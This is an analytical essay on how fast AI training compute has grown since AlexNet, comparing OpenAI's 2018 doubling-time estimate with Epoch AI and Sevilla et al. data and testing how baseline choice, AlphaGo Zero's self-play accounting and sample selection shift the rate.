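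Language models seem to have gone through the same change a little later. After 2017, their training compute grew about as fast as OpenAI's trend line because they started with small runs and were catching up with the largest systems in other fields. Growth among the ten largest language models then slowed around mid-2020, close to GPT-3's release. Growth measured while a field is catching up is a poor guide to its later growth, and OpenAI's chart may have the same problem.

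#### What counts as a frontier model

The 2022 and 2024 results for the largest models differ partly because the two studies defined that group differently. The 2022 study compared each system with others from about the same time, using the threshold of 0.76 standard deviations. In 2024, Epoch AI counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released.

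In the 2024 data, the training compute of the largest models grew 3.7-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024 under the old definition of "largest" and 5.3-fold a year under the new one. The new definition's exact cutoff matters little, since any cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20 gives annual growth between 5.15-fold and 5.44-fold.

Epoch AI says the new rule is less sensitive to outliers and to models with low compute, but doesn't explain why it gives a higher rate. The rate is probably higher because the two rules select different models at each end of the period. Around 2010 the database has few entries, so nearly every new model probably entered the top ten, including small ones, and these low early points make the line steeper. The old rule would have kept only models well above their contemporaries. In later years the database has many small models, which lower the average and let mid-sized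 models pass the old rule, while only the largest enter the top ten.

The training compute needed to rank among the ten largest models has risen sharply since AlexNet. In Epoch AI's records since 2010, the tenth-largest model at AlexNet's release took 6 × 10^15 FLOP, about 80 times less than AlexNet. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, the tenth-largest took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, about 60 million times more than AlexNet.

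The meaning of "large-scale" has also changed. The 2022 study used the term for systems that were large for their time, but Epoch AI now uses it for any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, a fixed threshold that some AI regulations also use. AlexNet was trained with less than 1/200,000 of that compute.

#### A test against GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

Epoch AI checked its growth rates of 4-fold and 5-fold a year by projecting forward from GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute. For March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, the projections are 1 × 10^25 FLOP at the 4-fold rate and 3 × 10^25 at the 5-fold rate. The estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25. For December 2023, the projections are 4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25, and the estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra is 5 × 10^25.

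Extrapolating from OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time would have given about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4, which is roughly 14 times too high. The figure for Gemini Ultra would have been about 34 times too high.

The data that gave the 4-fold and 5-fold rates included the models they were meant to predict, so this isn't a fair forecasting test. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI found 3.2-fold growth for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Those rates put GPT-4 between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a nearly ninefold range that includes the estimate of its actual training compute. An analyst in 2020 could have used this data to rule out OpenAI's rate, but not to determine the right one precisely.

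### Growth rates in 2025 and 2026

Later estimates are close to those of 2024. An Epoch AI page whose table runs to September 2025 covers growth in training compute for notable models since 2010. The top of the page gives 4.4-fold growth a year, but the results further down give 4.7-fold, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) also gives 4.4-fold, so the figure at the top may be out of date. The two rates differ little, giving doubling times of 5.6 and 5.4 months.

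The fit has an R² of 0.60, so publication date accounts for 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. The rest comes from differences between models of the same age, which can exceed a factor of 1,000. For example, the same table lists two models from October 2017, a small language model at about 3 × 10^17 FLOP and AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20.

For frontier models, Epoch AI starts its measurement in 2018 and finds growth of 4.2-fold a year. It also splits the growth into three parts:

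| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | about 40% |
| Length of training | 1.53-fold | about 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | about 27% |

The shares are calculated from the logarithms of the three rates, because the rates multiply. Their product is 3.6, less than 4.2, since some models lack data for one or more of the parts. Epoch AI left out utilisation, which also rose by about 1.1-fold a year, because only 22 models had an estimate for it. The number of chips is still the largest factor, as in OpenAI's 2018 account, but longer training now contributes almost as much.

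The growth rate people are now most likely to see covers only language models. Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, shows their training compute growing 5-fold a year since 2020, or doubling every 5.2 months. In a separate summary, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4-fold to 6-fold a year and lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run.

These two newer frontier rates start in 2018 and 2020, after AlexNet, while the 2024 update's rate of 5.3-fold a year started in 2010. The rate for notable models covers AlexNet's period but also starts in 2010, two years before AlexNet.

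The newest rates probably rest on older data than their dates suggest. The November dashboard reports that the trend among the five largest language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. At 5-fold a year, that rise would take 5.7 years, so the data would end around autumn 2025. The summary links to survey data from July 2026, but the largest known run it lists is Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. If the trend had continued, the largest run would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026.

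Either growth slowed after Grok 4, or companies trained larger models without releasing enough information to estimate their compute. The second explanation is quite plausible, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose their models' parameter counts, data sizes or compute, according to BestHub's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, a summary of Stanford's yearly report on AI. This lack of disclosure would also hide an acceleration, so the rate for 2026 is uncertain in both directions.

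### AlexNet as one record among hundreds

By late November 2026, the database tracked over 3,700 models, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Only a minority are notable, recent models with a compute estimate. The table that ends in September 2025 lists 428 of them, and AlexNet is the sixteenth, at 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. Epoch AI dates it to 30 September 2012, the day the ImageNet competition closed for submissions.

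AlexNet wasn't the largest run of its time in this table. A Google network from July 2012 that learned image features without labels took 6.0 × 10^17 FLOP, about 28% more than AlexNet. A Google language model from January 2013 took 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP, more than five times as much as AlexNet. OpenAI's chart included neither, so AlexNet looked like the largest run of 2012 there.

Many of OpenAI's other systems are also in the table, so readers can check how well the 2018 estimates have held up. The second column below converts OpenAI's values to FLOP.

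| System | OpenAI, 2018 (FLOP) | Epoch AI's table (FLOP) | New value divided by old |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 4.7 × 10^17 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 1.0 |
| Dropout | 1.8 × 10^17 | 2.7 × 10^17 | 1.5 |
| DQN | 2.3 × 10^15 | 2.8 × 10^15 | 1.2 |
| Seq2Seq | 7.3 × 10^18 | 5.6 × 10^19 | 7.7 |
| VGG | 8.5 × 10^18 | 1.2 × 10^19 | 1.4 |
| ResNets | 1.0 × 10^19 | 1.0 × 10^19 | 1.0 |
| Xception | 4.3 × 10^20 | 4.4 × 10^20 | 1.0 |
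| Neural Machine Translation | 6.8 × 10^21 | 6.6 × 10^21 | 1.0 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 1.9 × 10^21 | 2.2 × 10^21 | 1.2 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 1.6 × 10^23 (Carey's figure) | 6.5 × 10^20 | 0.004 |

Eight of the ten values agree within a factor of 1.5. Sevilla and colleagues followed OpenAI's methods and may have copied some of its values, including AlexNet's, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

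The new Seq2Seq value is almost exactly five times the 11,100 petaFLOP that OpenAI's inputs give. The translation system got its best results by averaging five networks, so the record probably counts all five. Epoch AI labels two other entries as ensembles, one of eight models and one of five. AlexNet's record counts only one network, although the winning competition entry averaged seven, so the database doesn't seem to treat ensembles consistently.

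Epoch AI's table now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 250 times lower than the value Carey used, and gives no reason for the change beside the table. Epoch AI's 2024 update still excluded AlphaGo Zero as an extreme case of high compute, but a run of that size wouldn't have been extreme. The new number could be a correction or a mistake. If it is right, AlphaGo Zero used only about 1,400 times AlexNet's compute, and the largest run on OpenAI's chart was Neural Machine Translation, at about 14,000 times.

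AlexNet remains a convenient baseline. Training Grok 4 took about a billion times as much compute as training AlexNet, which amounts to 30 doublings in just over 153 months. That is one doubling every 5.1 months, close to the rates from the larger datasets. At OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time, compute would have doubled 45 times over the same period, and Grok 4 would have used about 35,000 times as much compute as it did.

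General reports also compare later models with AlexNet. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), covers parameter and compute trends among notable models. Reports that measure compute in petaFLOP list AlexNet's total as 470. According to BestHub, the AI Index also compares carbon emissions, giving about 0.01 tonnes of CO2 for training AlexNet and 72,816 tonnes for Grok 4. Emissions therefore rose about 7 million-fold, far less than the billion-fold rise in compute. On these figures, training in 2025 performed roughly 150 times as many operations per tonne of CO2 as in 2012.

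## How much the growth rate depends on starting at AlexNet

AlexNet is easy to criticise as a baseline because three academics trained it on two consumer graphics cards. If companies could have trained a model with much more compute in 2012, part of the 300,000-fold rise from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero is due to a low starting point, and the growth rate measured from AlexNet is too high.

How large this error could be depends on whether the analyst divides one system's compute by another's or fits a line to many systems.

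### The ratio between two systems

OpenAI's 300,000-fold ratio amounts to 18.2 doublings in the 60.6 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, or one every 3.3 months. If AlexNet had used ten times as much compute, the ratio would be 30,000, which is 14.9 doublings, or one every 4.1 months. Annual growth would fall from about 12-fold to 7.7-fold, so the growth rate over this period depends somewhat on starting at AlexNet.

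The choice of baseline affects the growth rate less over a longer period. Grok 4 came out 153 months after AlexNet and used about 30 doublings more training compute. A baseline ten times higher would leave 26.7 doublings and lengthen the doubling time from 5.1 to 5.7 months.

The distortion shrinks as the total number of doublings grows, because raising the baseline tenfold always removes log2(10) = 3.32 of them. If D is the original number of doublings, the doubling time grows by a factor of D / (D − 3.32), an increase of 22% for AlphaGo Zero and about 12% for Grok 4. Elapsed time alone doesn't reduce the distortion. GPT-3 appeared 31 months after AlphaGo Zero but took at most about twice as much compute, so the same change to AlexNet's figure lengthens the AlexNet-to-GPT-3 doubling time by 21%, from 4.7 to 5.7 months.

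The factor of ten is arbitrary, but the competition entry and the year of experiments that led to it suggest less arbitrary ones. The table uses these alternative totals for AlexNet and leaves the later systems unchanged.

| What counts as AlexNet's compute | Multiple of one run | Doubling time to AlphaGo Zero (months) | Doubling time to Grok 4 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, trained once | 1 | 3.3 | 5.1 |
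| Five networks | 5 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| All seven, 10 pre-training passes | 7.8 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| All seven, 90 pre-training passes | 30 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Two GPUs busy for a whole year | 66 | 5.0 | 6.4 |

These rows overstate the distortion, because the teams behind AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4 surely also had trial runs that their compute figures leave out. Errors in the estimate for the single network matter less. Changing that estimate by a factor of three in either direction, the limit of OpenAI's margin of error, gives a doubling time of 3.1 to 3.6 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero and 4.9 to 5.4 months from AlexNet to Grok 4.

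With any of these totals, OpenAI's doubling time is still shorter than the 5.7 months that Sevilla and colleagues found for 2012 to 2022. For compute to have doubled every 5.7 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, AlexNet would have needed about 190 times its actual compute, or 8.9 × 10^19 FLOP. Two GTX 580s could barely have done that much in a full year at their rated peak.

### The fitted line

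OpenAI's 3.4 months came from a line through 15 systems, and a line spreads the influence of a bad first point over all the others. The slope of a log-linear fit is:

b = sum of (t − m) × y / S

Here t is a system's date in years, m is the average date of all the systems, and y is the base-10 logarithm of a system's compute. S is the sum of (t − m)² over all the systems. If someone revises the compute of a single system by d orders of magnitude, only that system's term changes, so:

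change in b = d × (t − m) / S

t − m is negative for an early system like AlexNet, so a higher compute estimate for AlexNet lowers the estimated growth rate. The formula uses the other systems' dates but not their compute values.

If each of OpenAI's 15 results is dated by its first appearance, the average date is early July 2015 and S is 44.5. AlexNet appeared 2.77 years before that average. Raising AlexNet's compute tenfold (d = 1) therefore changes the slope by −2.77 / 44.5 = −0.062 orders of magnitude a year. OpenAI's unrounded doubling time of 3.43 months corresponds to a slope of 1.053, so the new slope is 0.991 and the doubling time becomes 3.6 months.

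A tenfold error in AlexNet's compute therefore adds about 0.2 months to OpenAI's fitted doubling time and 0.7 months to the one calculated from the ratio. Even the 66-fold figure for a year of training raises the fitted doubling time only to 3.8 months. AlexNet's compute would have to be about 5.5 million times higher, more than eight times GPT-3's training compute, to raise the fitted doubling time to 5.7 months on its own.

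The dropout system's compute, like AlexNet's, might be too low. The dropout paper appeared in July 2012, slightly before AlexNet, and reported an even smaller run on a single GTX 580. Raising the compute of both systems tenfold gives a doubling time of 3.9 months.

#### AlexNet is above the line

AlexNet pulls the start of the trend line up, not down as the charge assumes. OpenAI printed only 11 of its 15 values, but this can be checked by filling in the rest with estimates from other sources: 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP for GoogleNet, 6.0 × 10^20 for the Dota program, 3.7 × 10^22 for AlphaZero, and Carey's 1.6 × 10^23 for AlphaGo Zero. A line through all 15 has a doubling time of 3.3 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4, so the reconstruction is probably about right.

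At AlexNet's date this line is at about 3.3 × 10^16 FLOP, and AlexNet took 14 times as much. AlexNet is about 30 times above the line that Lohn and Musser read from OpenAI's chart, but the difference doesn't matter here because AlexNet is well above both lines. Removing AlexNet from the sample makes growth look faster, with a doubling time of 3.1 months instead of 3.3.

The larger sample of Sevilla and colleagues has the same pattern. Their trend line for the 31 systems from AlexNet to AlphaZero starts at about 10^16 FLOP, and AlexNet is almost 50 times above it. Their line for 2012 to 2022 starts at about 10^17 FLOP, and AlexNet is nearly five times above that one.

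AlexNet's training compute was probably low compared with the biggest run possible in 2012, but it was high compared with the notable systems people actually trained. Only the comparison with trained systems affects a fitted line. The other matters for estimating how fast the largest possible run grew, which neither OpenAI nor Sevilla and colleagues measured.

#### Larger samples

The effect of a single point also falls as the sample grows. For n systems at equal intervals over L years, an error of one order of magnitude in the first or last point changes the slope by roughly 6 / (n × L). The 2022 study's sample has 91 systems over the ten years from 2012, so the change is about 0.007 orders of magnitude per year. A tenfold error in AlexNet's compute would therefore move the study's doubling time from 5.7 to 5.8 months. Real systems are concentrated in the later years, which gives early ones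 more influence, but the doubling time would still round to 5.8 months if this doubled the effect. With the 428 models in Epoch AI's later table, the effect is too small to notice.

### Larger runs and earlier ones

AlexNet wasn't the largest training run of its time in Epoch AI's records, so critics of using it as the baseline can also ask how fast compute grew when measured from another run of that period.

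#### Google's unsupervised network

The best-known alternative to AlexNet is Google's image network, which learned without labels. According to *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011), Google trained it for three days on a cluster of 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores. Epoch AI lists its training compute as only 28% above AlexNet's, although AlexNet was trained on two graphics cards.

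Hardware time gives a very different number. Suppose each core could perform about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, a reasonable peak for a server processor of that time. OpenAI assumed a utilisation of 17% for ordinary processors (CPUs), about half its figure for GPUs. The estimate is then:

16,000 × (2 × 10^10 FLOP/s) × (3 × 86,400 s) × 0.17 = 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP

This is 30 times AlexNet's total and more than 20 times Epoch AI's entry. At full speed the cluster could have performed 8.3 × 10^19 FLOP, so the entry implies a utilisation of 0.7%, much lower than in any GPU run discussed so far. Utilisation that low is possible, because a thousand machines training one network spend a lot of time waiting for one another, and 17% is only a rule of thumb. The entry may also be too low. It seems safest to treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

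#### The record AlexNet broke

In the data of Sevilla and colleagues, which didn't include the Google network, AlexNet set a record for training compute. The previous record holder was a language model for speech recognition that Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues described in *Recurrent neural network based language model* (2010). Its training took about 6.1 × 10^16 FLOP, and AlexNet's took about eight times as much two years later. That is 2.9 doublings in 24 months, or about one every eight months, which doesn't look like a sudden break.

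An Epoch AI table of the models trained on the most hardware includes two more early systems. A convolutional network from July 2011 by the Swiss laboratory IDSIA took 2.6 × 10^16 FLOP on four processors. SB-LM, a language model from June 2007, took an estimated 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP on 1,500 machines. That is three times AlexNet's total, even though SB-LM came five years earlier. A sister model, KN-LM, took 7.7 × 10^17 FLOP.

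The 2007 models predict words from counts of how often word sequences occur, so preparing them mostly involves counting and looking up values. For some older models, Epoch AI reports integer operations instead of floating-point ones where integer operations were the relevant kind. If it did so here, the 2007 figures and AlexNet's measure different kinds of arithmetic.

The next table gives the growth rate starting from each rival in turn. The end points are still AlphaGo Zero, at 300,000 times AlexNet's compute, and Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

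| Starting system | Date | FLOP | Doubling time to AlphaGo Zero (months) | Doubling time to Grok 4 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-LM | June 2007 | 1.4 × 10^18 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| Recurrent language model | September 2010 | 6.1 × 10^16 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| IDSIA's convolutional network | July 2011 | 2.6 × 10^16 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| Google's image network (Epoch AI's entry) | July 2012 | 6.0 × 10^17 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
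| Google's image network (from CPU time) | July 2012 | 1.4 × 10^19 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| Google's language model | January 2013 | 2.6 × 10^18 | 3.6 | 5.4 |

AlexNet gives the shortest doubling time to AlphaGo Zero of any baseline in the table, and so the fastest growth, but the margin is small. Apart from SB-LM and the high estimate for Google's image network, every baseline gives a doubling time of 3.3 to 4.0 months to AlphaGo Zero and 4.9 to 5.4 months to Grok 4.

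Starting from the 2010 language model instead of AlexNet gives a slower growth rate, even though the 2010 model took much less compute. The rate depends on the baseline's date as well as its compute. The earlier start adds 24 months but only 2.9 doublings, a slower pace than after 2012.

Only the SB-LM row changes the growth rate much, mainly because of its date. Starting there would mean that the largest known run hardly grew for five years and then grew rapidly. That is possible, but few researchers followed up on SB-LM in neural networks, so it is a weak starting point for the deep learning trend.

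Sevilla and colleagues also fitted a line to only the record-setting systems, those that took more compute than every earlier system in the dataset. Only seven systems from 2009 to 2016 qualify, and they give a doubling time of 7.2 months, with a 95% interval from 3.1 to 11.9 months. That interval is wide enough to include OpenAI's figure. The researchers warn against relying on such fits because a few extraordinary projects dominate them.

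Following one company gives a better check. Epoch AI traced the largest models of Google DeepMind (counting Google's earlier work) from July 2012, the month of the image network, to May 2024. Their training compute grew fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Compute also grew about fivefold a year from AlexNet to Grok 4, although that comparison links a university project to a company that didn't exist in 2012.

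### Whether the era began in 2010 or 2012

Sevilla and colleagues tested the starting year directly by running the same fit from 2010 and from 2012.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval (months) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2022 | 98 | 5.6 | 5.0 to 6.2 | 0.70 |
| 2012 to 2022 | 91 | 5.7 | 4.9 to 6.7 | 0.58 |

Starting the trend at AlexNet rather than earlier drops seven systems and changes the doubling time by 0.1 months. It also widens the interval and lowers R², partly because there is less growth to explain over a shorter period. Leaving out the large-scale systems gives the same two doubling times. The choice of boundary has little effect on the slower era before it, when compute doubled every 21.3 months if the era ends in 2009 and every 19.6 months if it ends in 2011.

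Both samples include AlexNet, so comparing them tests the effect of the starting year, not of AlexNet. The single-point calculation covers AlexNet and gives an effect of about the same size.

Sevilla and colleagues preferred 2010, against the common view that AlexNet began the deep learning era, though they called the date "up for reasonable debate". They found earlier systems that already had some or all of the features usually credited to AlexNet:

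- Size. A 2009 network had 100 million parameters, against AlexNet's 60 million, and networks from 2010 had up to nine hidden layers.
- GPUs. Researchers had explained their value for large models by 2005 and had trained convolutional networks on them by 2006.
- Results. Networks by Dan Cireşan and colleagues had clearly beaten earlier methods at reading handwritten digits, and one of them won a contest in recognising traffic signs. The 2010 language model beat its rivals on the Wall Street Journal test.

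They also pointed to speech recognition. Li Deng, Dong Yu and Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's creators, held a workshop on deep learning for speech in 2009. By 2012, four leading speech laboratories had published a joint account of how the method would bring major advances in their field. This suggests that speech researchers had changed their minds about deep learning before the ImageNet competition.

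This is a good argument about methods but a weaker one about compute. The 2009 network with 100 million parameters took about 10^15 FLOP to train, roughly 1/500 of AlexNet's total, so a network could match AlexNet's size with far less compute. Sevilla and colleagues describe training large models on GPUs as already common by 2010, while OpenAI calls it uncommon before 2012. A few well-known papers would be enough to support the first claim, but the second is about what most researchers did.

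Sevilla and colleagues saw no noticeable jump in compute between the two eras. The slope changed somewhere around 2010 to 2012, but the data don't determine the exact year. Later work, including *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, has mostly measured growth from 2010.

### Unused compute

AlexNet could still be "low" in the first sense, meaning that it used far less compute than was available. Epoch AI's conjecture of a "compute overhang" before 2018 is a version of this idea.

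Some evidence from the time fits the conjecture. According to the Google paper, researchers usually shrank their datasets and models so that training would finish in a practical amount of time, and this led to poor results. As a rough measure of how much compute was going unused, Google's cluster at full speed could have performed about 180 times AlexNet's training compute in three days. If AlexNet had used 190 times as much compute, the doubling time between it and AlphaGo Zero would have been 5.7 months instead of 3.3. A gap of that size could, in principle, account for all of the unusually fast growth before 2018.

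In practice the gap was probably smaller, because no training program runs at full speed. The estimate at 17% utilisation gives 4.8 months, so catching up would explain a little over half of the difference. Some of the available compute may also have been unusable. OpenAI noted that the infrastructure for training on many GPUs was uncommon from 2012 to 2014. If researchers had the chips but lacked software that could train one network on hundreds of them, growth after 2012 would reflect engineering as much as a willingness to scale up.

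If the conjecture is right, it would be a mistake to adjust AlexNet's compute upwards, because the run was that small and growth from it was that fast. It would also be a mistake to forecast that the same rate would last after researchers had used up the slack.

Epoch AI offers the conjecture only as "one plausible story" and doubts it because it lacks the information to say what caused the slowdown around 2018, and because the estimated slowdown depends on how the trend is fitted. Including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero lowers growth after the bend from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year, because these two systems raise the line just before it. If the fit excludes them but allows a sudden jump as well as a bend, the rate is 4.8-fold a year, and the break could fall anywhere from September 2014 to June 2020. A break in 2014 would leave only about two years after AlexNet for the fast growth that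 the conjecture is meant to explain.

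## How much the growth rate depends on the last systems and on the sample

OpenAI's chart shows a 300,000-fold rise in training compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. AlexNet's value is accurate to within a factor of two or three, but published values for AlphaGo Zero differ by a factor of about 500 because of the way the program learned.

### Counting AlphaGo Zero's operations

AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a 40-day run in which it played 29 million games. Before each move it ran 1,600 simulations, each of which followed a line of play to a new position and used its neural network once to evaluate that position. Meanwhile, 64 GPUs trained the network on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions from recent games.

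The paper gives no operation count, but it can be calculated with the same rule for convolutional layers as AlexNet's. The network has 40 residual blocks, each with two convolutional layers of 256 filters of 3 × 3, applied to a board of 19 × 19 points. One layer takes 361 × 256 × 2,304 = 213 million multiply-adds, so the 80 layers take 17 billion, or 34 billion FLOP per position. The paper also omits the length of a game. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) assumes an average of 211 moves, which gives the following totals.

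| Part of the 40-day run | Positions the network processed | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | 29 million × 211 × 1,600 = 9.8 × 10^12 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| Testing new versions of the network (400 games each) | 4.2 × 10^11 | 1.4 × 10^22 |
| Adjusting the weights | 3.1 million × 2,048 = 6.3 × 10^9 | 6.5 × 10^20 |

Playing the games took about 500 times as much compute as learning from them, even though only learning needs a backward pass. The compute total for the games may be somewhat overestimated, because most of them ended early when the program resigned a lost position.

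Hardware time shows the same imbalance. Silver and colleagues don't report how many machines played the games, but *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* infers the number from the thinking time per move. By its method, the 40-day run needed about 1,400 machines with four Google TPUs each, or some 5,700 TPUs, to play the games, while 64 GPUs adjusted the weights.

#### Three published values

OpenAI published no calculation for AlphaGo Zero. Multiplying AlexNet's value by 300,000 gives about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and Carey's figure is 1.6 × 10^23. The dataset behind the 2022 study gives 3.4 × 10^23, very close to the count above. Carey's figure is just under half the count for the games, possibly because it counts each multiply-add as one operation instead of two. This is only a guess, since shorter games could also explain part of the gap.

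Epoch AI's newer table lists 6.5 × 10^20 for this entry. This equals the total for adjusting the weights, so Epoch AI has almost certainly stopped counting the compute used for the games.

The compute AlphaGo Zero used to play its training games can defensibly be counted or left out. AlexNet learned from existing photographs, and its compute figure includes nothing for producing them, so counting only the weight adjustments treats the two systems alike. But AlphaGo Zero had no data until it played, so it couldn't have been trained without those games.

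OpenAI's own reasoning can support either counting AlphaGo Zero's self-play games or leaving them out. All 29 million games were used to train one model, which favours counting them. But self-play games are as easy to spread over many machines as the ensembles that OpenAI left out, and OpenAI called AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero the most visible public example of "massive algorithmic parallelism".

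The choice has a large effect on the ratio and a smaller one on the fitted line:

| Value for AlphaGo Zero (FLOP) | Multiple of AlexNet | Doubling time from the ratio (months) | Doubling time from a line through 15 systems (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 × 10^23 (OpenAI, implied) | 300,000 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 3.4 × 10^23 (2022 dataset) | 720,000 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 6.5 × 10^20 (Epoch AI's newer table) | 1,400 | 5.8 | 3.9 |

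Without AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, the ratio gives a doubling time of 5.8 months, almost the same as the 5.7 months that the larger datasets gave for 2012 to 2022. The match is partly coincidence, because AlphaGo Zero would then no longer be the largest run on the chart. AlphaZero also learned from self-play, and if leaving out its games lowered its value by the same factor of about 250, the fitted line would have a doubling time of 4.5 months.

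### Leaving systems out of OpenAI's sample

Dropping systems entirely is a simpler test because it doesn't require deciding how to count self-play. The reconstructed sample of OpenAI's 15 systems has a doubling time of 3.3 months. The next table shows the results of refitting the sample with some systems removed.

| Systems left out | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.3 |
| AlexNet | 3.1 |
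| AlphaGo Zero | 3.6 |
| DQN | 3.7 |
| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | 3.8 |
| DQN, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | 4.3 |
| All but the seven record-setters | 3.4 |

DQN, the small Atari program, affects the slope slightly more than AlphaGo Zero does. Both make growth look faster, because DQN lies about 300 times below the trend line near the start of the period and AlphaGo Zero lies well above it near the end.

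The last row keeps only the systems that used more training compute than every earlier one in the sample: the dropout network, AlexNet, the 2013 network from *Visualizing and Understanding Conv Nets*, VGG, DeepSpeech2, Neural Machine Translation and AlphaGo Zero. These systems give almost the same doubling time as the whole sample. Including smaller systems therefore didn't distort OpenAI's estimate of how fast the largest runs grew, at least among the runs it knew about.

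### The same five years with twice as many systems

Sevilla and colleagues refitted the growth trend over OpenAI's period, from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero in December 2017, using 31 systems from their own dataset. They then split the systems into regular-scale and large-scale and repeated the fits for later years.

| Period | Group | Systems | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval (months) |
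|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | All | 31 | 3.7 | 2.8 to 6.2 |
| September 2012 to December 2017 | Regular-scale | 24 | 4.5 | 3.2 to 7.8 |
| September 2015 to December 2017 | Large-scale | 7 | 3.0 | 2.1 to 3.5 |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | All | 62 | 4.5 | 3.3 to 7.1 |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | Regular-scale | 47 | 4.2 | 3.1 to 6.0 |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | Large-scale | 15 | 8.7 | 5.4 to 14.6 |

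With twice as many systems, the estimated doubling time rose only from 3.4 to 3.7 months, so OpenAI's small, hand-picked sample wasn't the main reason for its fast rate. But five years of data couldn't distinguish OpenAI's rate from the slower rate for the whole decade. The interval for the 31 systems includes both OpenAI's 3.4 months and the 5.7 months that the same dataset gives for the decade.

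#### One trend that slowed

These fits help to choose between Sevilla and colleagues' two interpretations, a single trend that slowed after 2017 or two trends mixed together. If there was a single trend, OpenAI measured its fast part, and the longer study averaged the fast and slow parts.

The two periods have doubling times of 3.7 and 4.5 months, but a single line fitted to both gives 5.7 months, longer than either. This can happen only if the level of compute dropped between the periods. In the fitted lines, typical compute falls from about 10^21 FLOP at the end of the first period to about 5 × 10^19 FLOP at the start of the second, a factor of 20.

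The fitted trend drops 20-fold within a month where the first line ends and the second begins, but nobody's training runs shrank that much. Slower growth alone wouldn't produce such a drop. The last few large systems of 2017 probably pulled up the end of the first line, and the dataset has more small systems from later years.

#### Two trends mixed together

In the other reading, the large-scale systems form a trend of their own. Removing them lengthens the doubling time for OpenAI's period from 3.7 to 4.5 months. After 2017, the remaining systems keep nearly the same pace, with a doubling time of 4.2 months. The drop between the two periods also shrinks, from about 20-fold to about 5-fold.

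The steady growth of the ordinary systems is good evidence for this reading, which Sevilla and colleagues preferred partly because it predicted better after 2017 and partly because spending jumped. The large systems fit it less well. Their doubling time rose from 3.0 to 8.7 months, and the two intervals don't overlap. When the data are split, the slowdown therefore appears in the large-scale group and is far sharper than in the single-trend account. DeepMind's Go programs probably make up most of the seven large systems before 2018, since the dataset has five of them from those years. The fast growth in that period may reflect one laboratory's project more than a trend.

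Sevilla and colleagues also write that either the longer period or separating out the large systems is enough to explain why their growth rate differs from OpenAI's. Their numbers support the first explanation better. Separating out the large systems removes about half of the difference, while extending the period to 2022 gives a doubling time of 5.7 months whether or not the large systems are included.

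### Whether the largest Go programs are off-trend

A reader of the 2022 study objected that two programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, were shaping the large-scale trend. AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals in January 2017, used 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP according to the dataset, 22 times as much as the largest earlier run. AlphaGo Zero used more than twice as much as AlphaGo Master, and no system in the dataset passed it until August 2021.

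The reader argued that the two programs' effect on the growth rate depended on their position in the series as well as how much compute they used. When OpenAI did its analysis, AlphaGo Zero was near the end of the series and made growth look fast. By 2022, both programs were in the first half of the large-scale period, where they made growth look slow. The reader thought DeepMind had simply been willing to use more compute on Go than anyone had used on anything else.

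One of the researchers replied that he was personally sympathetic to this view. He said that including the two programs left the middle estimate of the slope unchanged but made it much noisier, and he pointed to the study's fits for record-setting systems. From 2016 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues found:

| Record-setting systems, 2016 to 2022 | Number | Doubling time (months) | Upper limit of growth per year | R² |
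|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 7 | 8.5 | about 40-fold | 0.66 |
| Without them | 9 | 7.5 | about 4-fold | 0.93 |

Removing the two Go programs raises the number of records from seven to nine, because several later systems then become records. The doubling time changes by only a month, but the upper limit on growth falls by a factor of ten, so the reply holds for this sample.

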